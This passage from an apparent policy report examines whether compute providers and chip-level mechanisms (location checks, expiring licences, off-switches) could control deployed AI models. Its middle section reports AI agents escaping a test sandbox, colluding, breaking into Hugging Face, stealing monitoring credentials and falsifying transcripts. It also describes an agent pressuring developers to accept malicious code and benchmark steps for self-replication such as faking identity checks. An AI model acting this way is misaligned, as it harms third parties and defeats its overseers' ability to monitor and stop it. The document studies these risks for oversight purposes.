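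Microsoft could therefore use its business records to corroborate an allegation, but those records had not led it to make the allegation itself. In both cases the first warning about the customer's purpose came from outside the provider. A provider that rents accelerators to the operator of an open-weight model will probably also depend on outsiders, such as journalists, former employees or victims, for such warnings.

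Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, which are divisions of a customer's account with their own services, instead of closing the whole account. Smith said that the company's work on Israel's cybersecurity would continue. If the company in the invented case had kept its hospital tool and its unlicensed model in separate subscriptions, the provider could have stopped the model without stopping the hospital tool. Regulators could require large customers to separate their services like this. That requirement would help with careless or cooperative customers, but a dishonest one would run the unlicensed model inside the hospital tool's subscription.

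Both customers had alternatives. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reported that Parler had a bare-bones web page through a Russian-owned service eleven days after the suspension. Sources quoted by Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, said the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

### When a customer uses several providers

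Heim and colleagues compare a customer who splits its work among providers to a money launderer who breaks a large sum into deposits too small to report.

Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times as much computing power to train as the last. If a government sets its threshold just above the current generation, the developer of the next one would have to split the work among more than ten providers to keep each share under the threshold. Few providers are big enough. By one estimate, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

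This works much less well for deployments than for training. The machines in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so splitting them among companies is slow and awkward, whereas copies of a deployed model answer prompts independently. Suppose a rule applied to any customer using at least 1,000 accelerators for inference. An operator that needed 3,000 could rent 750 from each of four providers and send each prompt to whichever had spare capacity, and its users would notice no difference.

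A better response is for providers to compare records, perhaps with the cryptographic matching that Heim and Egan proposed. Heim and colleagues also recommend recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has used in total. Adding up those speeds across the four providers would reveal the 3,000 accelerators. But small providers have to take part as well as large ones, and the comparison fails if the operator has rented through four shell companies that nobody has connected.

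Providers would also need legal protection to act together. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to restrain trade, but the US District Court for the Western District of Washington found no evidence that the two had acted in concert. An Amazon executive had sworn that the company never discusses one customer with another. If several providers agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could cite their agreement as the evidence of joint action that Parler lacked. The customer would still have to prove that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably, but few companies would want to risk this without a statute to protect them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing customers' details could raise antitrust problems.

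### When the provider is also the developer

A company that runs its models in its own data centres would have to enforce the rules against itself. A provider that has invested in a developer has a similar conflict of interest, because by cutting the developer off it would lose a large customer and damage its investment. Heim and colleagues gave Google as an example of a company that hosts its own models, and Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of providers investing in developers. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

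Heim and colleagues suggest several forms of outside supervision besides the whistleblower schemes and inspections mentioned earlier. Regulators could keep a register of chip sales and check it against what a company declares. Governments could license compute providers, and make the licence or the supply of advanced chips depend on compliance. They could also require providers and developers to be more independent of each other, or use competition law to limit their closest partnerships.

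These measures could work, but they give up much of what made compute providers attractive as intermediaries. A private company with its own records and the ability to cut off computing power was supposed to do the checking for the government. When a developer supplies its own computing power, the government has to do the checking itself. It might as well then inspect directly how the developer handles its models, and use the hardware records as supporting evidence.

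The problem is worst for internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work, such as programming or research, perhaps long before releasing it. There is no outside customer to investigate and no contract to end. The public doesn't see the outputs either, so a warning like those Amazon and Microsoft received from outside could come only from an employee.

SB 1047's section on computing clusters referred throughout to a "customer", and it is doubtful that a company using its own machines would have counted as one. The bill instead covered such companies through its rules for developers. A developer had to assess a covered model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, which would have included most internal work. It also had to be able to shut the model down wherever it still controlled it, though the company itself would have controlled the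 shutdown. An outside auditor was to check the developer's compliance every year from 2026, which is a long interval if a model is already causing trouble.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

A few cloud companies can already remove a service that millions of people use. Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, had less than two days' notice before Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next provision, which allowed Amazon to terminate "immediately upon notice" if it had grounds to suspend the service. Any breach was grounds for suspension, and Amazon's policy prohibited illegal content and anything "otherwise objectionable".

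Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, though she did not dismiss Parler's claims. She also noted that Parler had made no free-speech claim, since First Amendment rights apply only against the government. A customer's protection against its provider therefore comes mostly from their contract, which the provider usually writes. Heim and colleagues encourage providers to add rules on AI safety to their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. That would make enforcement quicker and extend providers' private power over businesses that depend on rented accelerators. They warn separately that the cost of complying with new regulation could keep smaller providers out of the market, which would leave even fewer providers with that power.

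They reply that legislation should govern the use of the switch. A statute would specify when a developer may lose access to computing power, divide responsibility between government and industry, and provide for appeals and corrective action. A customer that loses service on a regulator's order can challenge the order in court and invoke constitutional rights that it does not have against a private company.

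Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, has made such orders harder to justify. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the Act subjects government restrictions on computing to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The Act binds only the government, so companies can still enforce their terms. An operator in Montana could therefore have a strong defence against a regulator but almost none against its provider. This gives officials a reason to avoid a formal order and quietly press the provider to act under its contract, where the customer has the fewest rights. To protect customers properly, a statute would also have to restrict the provider's discretion.

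Fair procedure also takes time. Microsoft brought in an outside law firm, discussed its decision with the customer and disabled only part of the service, but it announced the decision seven weeks after the *Guardian*'s report. Amazon acted within two days of its notice, leaving the dispute to be argued afterwards. A possible compromise is suspension pending review, in which the provider stops the workload at once and an independent body has a few days to confirm or reverse the decision. Even a few days without service would be too long for the hospitals in the invented case, so the rule would need an exception for essential services. That exception would give operators with something to hide a reason to share their servers with an essential service.

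## Would cutting off computing power stop an AI agent acting without permission?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command or a web request, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then decides what to do next. Every decision requires inference, so the agent stops when the accelerators running its model stop. Whether anyone can stop them depends on where the model runs.

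The simplest case is a model running on machines that its developer controls. The developer can switch it off even if the agent is breaking into computers on another continent, because the agent's decisions are still computed on the developer's machines. Stopping the agent is harder if a copy of the weights runs on machines that the agent, or a person helping it, has rented. The developer cannot reach that copy, so stopping it depends on the compute provider's identity checks and its power to disconnect a customer. The worst case is a set of copies running with many providers, or on accounts hijacked from genuine customers. Each provider can then stop only the copies on its own machines, and any surviving copy may start others.

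The best-documented incident of 2026 took place on machines under the developer's control. For copies running elsewhere, the evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not intended for release could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

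Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

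In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity. Staff trace it to a test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
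| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family |
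| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version of the model, which they had since found |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but the first shutdowns came more than eleven days after the agents reached the internet because the company failed to recognise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. By the time OpenAI acted, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July and does not know why, so the attack may have died down without anyone deciding to stop it.

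OpenAI then took ten days to find every running version of the model. The last one was handling little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. A list of occupied accelerators might have helped, because a loaded model takes up memory even when it receives few requests.

These timings come from OpenAI alone. METR did not examine the company's response and had not seen its report before publication. OpenAI had an interest in presenting itself well, although much of what it disclosed is embarrassing.

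### Whether an outside provider could have helped

OpenAI does not mention any outside supplier of accelerators noticing the agents or helping to stop them. The agents did take over a container (a self-contained software environment) belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and relayed their traffic through it. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. The agents' models never ran there, so shutting down the container would have closed one route to Hugging Face but left the agents running.

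A firm renting accelerators to OpenAI would have had little reason to suspect the attack, because its measurements would have shown inference, which an AI company runs all day. If the firm had learned of the attack, the surest way to stop it would have been to suspend OpenAI's account, which could also have cut off ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI puts more faith in monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after learning what to look for. It has also set a stricter rule for responders, who are now expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, that rule could have stopped the agents about five hours sooner. During those hours, the agents read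 hundreds of internal passwords and keys and gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud.

That cluster is the best argument for giving an outside provider some role even when the developer controls the model. The agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with enough control over a developer's management software might block a shutdown order or falsify the records. A cloud company could still switch off the machines, because its controls operate at a lower level than that software. This was unnecessary in July because OpenAI's own staff stopped the tests.

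### Other incidents in testing

Another case that month involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on seven models between 25 and 28 July, and agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and pressured its developers to accept it, but they refused.

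AISI ended the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert. Although it had not developed the models, it was running the programs that turned them into agents, so it could stop the agents itself. AISI writes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

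Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes another case, at the security firm Irregular, in which a configuration error gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. The model exploited a flaw in a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. Some of these were much milder than the July attack.

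### Could an agent rent its own machines?

OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to copy their model to outside hardware. An agent that tried would have to obtain its own weights, find money, open an account with a provider, install the model and keep it running undetected.

AISI's *RepliBench* measures these abilities separately, in 20 evaluations. In one, the agent has to sign up for a cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to fool a simple identity check with a fabricated document and a matching photograph. Others test whether it can install working copies of itself across a network. AISI runs everything in a closed environment and simulates outside services such as payment firms where it can. It tests the steps separately because a model that cannot manage a necessary step probably cannot replicate, though a model that manages each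 one might still fail to combine them.

In the first round, published in 2025, AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when it faced their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time scores

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%.

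If every computing provider's identity check stops 93% of false applications, an AI agent that applies to ten providers has about an even chance of being accepted by at least one. Providers could lower that chance by telling each other about applications they have refused.

The models were good at using providers' websites and choosing suitable machines, but they failed the identity check completely. AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators were improving quickly.

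The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the latest overall figures. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. AISI judged that they were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

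Later reviews broadly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, compared the RepliBench study with another from 2025 that tested fewer but more complete scenarios. The two studies suggested opposite conclusions, and neither showed an agent continuing to replicate through a realistic series of obstacles.

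But both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the agents in AISI's July 2026 tests were more resourceful. One opened accounts with six internet-service providers, despite checks meant to block automated sign-ups. This suggests that a provider asking only for a working email address should expect agents among its applicants. It does not show that agents can pass a proper identity check, because such services ask for much less than a cloud company renting out expensive accelerators.

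An identity check is also weak against an agent with a human accomplice, who can use genuine documents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats replication that people launch deliberately as a separate threat from replication that an agent starts itself. When people launch it, the check still gives investigators a name.

An agent might also avoid renting servers by starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised replication may be more likely there, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article based on TechCrunch reporting. The servers and the software for running powerful models are already in place, and no provider would ask for identification.

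### When copies run in many places

Suppose an agent has copies running with ten providers, and each provider independently has a 90% chance of finding and stopping its copy within a day. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one copy survives the day, and a surviving copy may have time to start more. Providers would do better if the first one to find a copy warned the others what to look for.

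Cutting off an agent is harder when it uses a hijacked account, because the account holder is a real customer who has already passed the identity check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login details, though not to run their own models. A provider might notice if a small web shop suddenly started running a large language model, but the same activity would look normal on an AI company's account. Suspending a hijacked account also cuts off its owner, who is a victim of the hijacking.

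Agents are getting better at taking over machines. Albeu reports that in a controlled experiment by Palisade Research, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a full cycle of self-replication in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Surviving for long on the open internet would be a different challenge, because owners can discover the intrusion and reclaim their machines.

Some copies of an AI agent might not need a data centre. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes tests by Anthropic on poorly secured household devices. Some models completed the whole self-replication process only after Anthropic removed some of the security steps. Anthropic warned that such copies would have no central off switch, and any duties that a law might place on compute providers would not cover them.

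### Preparing providers for an emergency

Identity checks would be most useful against an agent trying to rent hardware without human help. They would have to cover much smaller customers than the know-your-customer schemes described earlier do, because a single copy of the agent needs so little hardware. A cheaper option is to require proof of identity from anyone who rents, even briefly, the types of accelerator that can run such a model.

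A developer that discovers a stolen copy of its weights would also need to reach providers quickly. Each large provider could keep an emergency contact on duty at all hours and have a way to verify that a request comes from the developer. Otherwise, anyone could pose as a developer to shut down a competitor.

A contact is of limited use until someone has information to pass on. OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation.

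Providers should therefore preserve records before they delete anything. Pausing a suspicious workload stops the agent at once, and saving a copy of the machine's memory and disk keeps the evidence. Providers also need to keep ordinary logs for longer than an attack lasts. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised file that its agents wrote to 20 April, three months before it understood what they had done. A provider that kept network logs for only 30 days would by then have lost those from the beginning of the attack.

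An agent may also find it harder to alter records held by an outside provider. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Investigators could check such a claim against a provider's own network and billing records, unless the agent had also broken into the provider.

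## Can the chips themselves enforce limits?

An operator that runs a model on its own accelerators (arrangement D) has no supplier who can cut it off. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would instead build the control into the chip or server, which would report on its own use or stop working under certain conditions, whoever owns it. Their inventors mostly designed them to address other problems, chiefly the smuggling of chips to China and the training of very large models. Some of the mechanisms would also help control a model already in use, but others would hardly affect it.

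### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

The mechanism closest to general use establishes where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place, called the landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, then sends back the result, and the landmark times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

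Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives the signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal went out and back, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg:

300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,500 km.

If a chip replies to a message from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. This rules out mainland China. In practice the chip will be nearer, because light in optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. If routers and the chip use 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 600 km. Replies to several servers at known locations narrow the area further.

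An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, so the rule has to treat a slow reply as a failure. But chips that haven't been moved sometimes reply slowly too. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the verifier therefore has to set its time limit above the slowest of these replies, and every millisecond of slack lets an operator hide about 100 km of fibre. If a chip in the approved building could answer in 2 milliseconds but the limit is 10, the operator could move it 800 km away, run a private line back to the building and still pass.

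One proposed remedy is to put a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the reply bypasses the owner's computers and the public internet. In simulations, the timing slack fell from about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. The simulations had only one chip in each radio cell, whereas a real site might have thousands.

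Someone with physical access to a chip and the right laboratory equipment might extract its key and put it in a decoy. The decoy would answer from the approved building, without a relay, while the real chip worked elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increment a shared counter, and the order they reach it in differs from chip to chip. On 24 rented H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

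However, each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If a cheat made the program just 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds gained would cover 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge the timing problem and say further work must establish whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

The simpler scheme, which uses keys and ordinary internet connections, is cheap. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. They also warn that the method cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply. This is a serious gap for catching smugglers but a small one for overseeing deployments, because a chip that serves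 a model to the public has both power and a connection.

Knowing a chip's location would give the authorities an address to inspect under arrangement D, but it would not tell them which model is running there. The victim of a harmful AI service would report an internet address rather than a chip's serial number, so somebody would still have to match that address to the chip.

### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

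In December 2025, Nvidia announced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. The data-centre operator installs a program that collects power draw, temperature, network delay and other readings. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, the system signs these readings with a certificate built into each chip, and Nvidia's servers check them. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (May 2026) reported that the service was generally available and free.

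Use of the tool was voluntary at first. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool at some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than twice the 60,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, by the estimate mentioned earlier.

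TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no procedure or penalty for companies that don't comply. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove a program that runs on its own servers. Nvidia has promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and it could treat missing reports as grounds for a visit.

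The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such tools. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion and order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An advisory on Mondaq says that a companion version then went into the Senate's annual defence bill.

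The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported advanced chips.

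Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its own software makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

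The Act would do little directly to limit deployed models. It covers chips that leave the United States, so an operator running a model in Texas would be unaffected. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, and that the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

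### Licences that expire

A licensed chip would hold an allowance, measured in time or operations, that shrinks as it works. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a fresh random number, and the operator sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and tops up the allowance. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. Without a valid signature, the chip stops or slows down when its allowance runs out.

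*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the most detailed design, by James Petrie, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences separately and can halt circuitry that the chip needs. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A different scheme, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has used a similar principle to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

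A cut to 1% would make a large training run impractical by stretching 90 days of work to about 25 years. It would be much less effective against a deployment. The 64 accelerators in the earlier example could still process up to about 170 million tokens a day, enough for about 330,000 answers of 500 tokens. If the limit slowed only the arithmetic, a chip serving a single user might generate text almost as fast as before. In the example, the arithmetic for each token would take 10 milliseconds after a hundredfold slowdown, still less than the 25 milliseconds needed to fetch the weights. A licence meant to control deployments would therefore have to stop the chip or slow its memory as well as its arithmetic.

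Rajaraman and colleagues combine the licence with the location check. Each time a chip passes the check, it receives a short lease to keep computing. If the lease lapses, the chip pauses until it next passes. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check. The time limit that Rajaraman and colleagues use rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so if a failed check permanently erased the key, an honest chip checked every hour would last about six weeks on average. Their verifier flags a chip only after it has missed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing that many if the misses are independent.

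An expiring licence is the closest thing to an off-switch for a model on privately owned hardware. But it stops everything running on the machine, much as closing a cloud account stops everything running under that account. In the earlier case, a regulator would still be unable to stop the unlicensed model without risking the hospital scheduling tool.

### Meters and limits on connections

On-chip metering would extend compute accounting to operators who own their hardware and could otherwise misreport their usage. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power. Nvidia included them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges them the weakest option against an operator who cheats, because firmware can access them. Stronger designs would put the counter in Petrie's security blocks or in a separate sealed processor.

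One proposal would make a chip stop working once it has performed a fixed total amount of computation. As with the thresholds discussed earlier, a daily allowance would suit deployed systems better, though it would limit only the harms that grow with the volume of use.

Limits on the connections between chips would probably do the least to control models in use. They would let a small group of chips, called a pod, exchange data at full speed but restrict traffic with chips outside it. One version, from a US Commerce Department request for comment, would cap outside traffic at 1 gigabyte a second. This would slow large training runs, which need fast links among thousands of chips. But new training methods are reducing even that effect, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

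A deployed model needs fast links only among the chips that share one copy of it. If the copy fits in a pod, the rest of the traffic is text. At about four bytes per token, the 17 billion tokens a day in the earlier example come to less than 1 megabyte a second, a thousandth of the proposed limit. The limit would therefore affect only models too large for one pod. It also wouldn't keep weights from leaving, because a 100-gigabyte file could get out in under two minutes.

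### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programmable scheme, FlexHEG, that could include most of these functions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a tamper-proof box that would hold each AI chip together with a small supervising processor. The processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, check them against agreed rules and be able to prove compliance without revealing the customer's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions built into new accelerators and others retrofitted to existing ones.

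Of these mechanisms, only FlexHEG might distinguish one model from another on the same hardware. Its designers expect it to verify the conditions under which a model is deployed, as well as how it was trained. If the supervising processors in the hypothetical company's 40 servers allowed only weights whose fingerprints appear on an approved list to run, the hospital tool would keep working and the unlicensed model would not start, wherever the company copied it.

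A chip that runs only approved weights would also block an altered open-weight model, whereas ordinary attestation would only report an unknown fingerprint. But the chip would block a researcher's harmless changes too, and people adjust open models constantly. Somebody would have to approve every version, or the rule would end most independent work on the chips it covered. A list of banned models would avoid that burden, but anyone could evade it by changing one weight. Neither kind of list would stop a fraudster from writing phishing messages with a permitted model.

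The designers say they are confident that some variant is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Strong physical protection could take several years. The designers also doubt that fully automatic checking on the device will be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much the supervising processor would slow the chip.

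### How close each mechanism is to use

Ansari, whose ratings of point-of-use controls are discussed above, rated a separate set of 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Several appear in more than one row below because a simple version is ready long before a secure one.

| Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| **Deployable now** | Cloud billing records; workload classification for cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; access control by cloud providers; export controls; licensing based on developers' own reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
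| **Near-term:** needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists disguise; power monitoring that identifies AI work; know-your-customer rules; chip registries; location by software; remote attestation on commercial hardware; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
| **Needs research and development:** plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering; tamper-resistant location hardware; proof of what a protected workload did; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
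| **Speculative** | Networking limits built into chips; training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; remote disablement, as a political matter |

These ratings are one author's judgements from published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. They concern whether people could build a mechanism, not whether it would help oversee deployments. Ansari notes that most of the 20 mechanisms target training, and that the literature has no comprehensive framework for governing inference through hardware.

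A few entries in the table are already out of date. Ansari found no systematic test of workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, but Rahman and Tajdari have since run one, and Nvidia has begun to require its location software. The lower half of the table remains more accurate and still contains almost everything that would make a chip enforce a limit by itself.

### The dispute over off-switches

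Nvidia and many security engineers object that a remote off-switch is a weakness others could exploit. When Nvidia introduced its location software, it said the software had no kill switch (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*, 2025). Nvidia also has a commercial motive, since a foreign buyer that suspects Washington can turn off its data centre may look for another supplier.

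An attacker could exploit a chip's off switch in different ways, depending on its design. If the chip obeys a signed order to stop, whoever steals the signing key can stop every chip that accepts it. If the chip relies on expiring licences, a thief with the key can license smuggled chips, and an attacker who disables the licensing service can halt honest customers' chips as their licences expire. A flaw in the circuit that checks signatures could be worse, because nobody can patch a circuit. Researchers have repeatedly broken a similar technology, the protected area in Intel's processors called SGX, despite Intel's resources and years of repairs.

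Governments also object to remote disablement. Most advanced chips depend on American companies, so it would give the United States power over other countries' computing. Proponents often compare their plans with nuclear inspections, but Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their facilities remotely.

Proponents would guard against abuse by dividing control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments, so that no single state or thief could use the system alone. They also recommend open-source designs for the supervising processor, so that outsiders could examine them for flaws and hidden functions. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details of shared control, including what happens when one party does not respond.

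Suspending chips instead of destroying them limits the harm from accidental failure, as does issuing licences that last long enough for engineers to repair a broken licensing service. But longer licences unavoidably delay enforcement. A 30-day licence protects hospitals from an outage for up to 30 days, and it also lets the operator of a harmful model keep running it for up to 30 days before refusal of a new licence takes effect. A one-hour licence stops the harmful model within an hour, but makes hospitals dependent on a server that must almost never fail.

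The trade-off is harder for deployments than for training. A training run can save its progress and resume after a false alarm, but people may be depending on a deployed model when it stops. The safeguards that proponents suggest would make abuse by a single government less likely, but an error could still stop many services at once. This is a good reason to begin with mechanisms that only report, and to use expiring licences only on chips whose failure would not endanger anyone.

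### Chips already sold, and owners with tools

A function built into next year's chips would not affect chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the start of 2027, enough chips would have the controls sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

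Older chips would remain useful for deployments long after developers had stopped training their best models on them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s each year. At that rate, more than 95% would still be working after ten years, although failures may become more common with age. An operator could keep running open-weight models on unmodified H100s for most of that time.

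Some controls could be added to chips already in use. A firmware update might add location checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use, so they would not rely on the chip's own security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a location device fitted beside the chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The authorities would first have to find the chips through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers, and the owners they most want to reach are the least likely to report. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that requires no new hardware. An official would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy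 or consulate.

Owners have time to attack the chips they hold. The security features in today's accelerators protect one cloud customer from another, and were not designed to resist a determined owner with physical access. Ansari divides such owners into three groups. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded groups could interfere with a chip's power supply or deduce its secrets from the electricity it uses. States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits.

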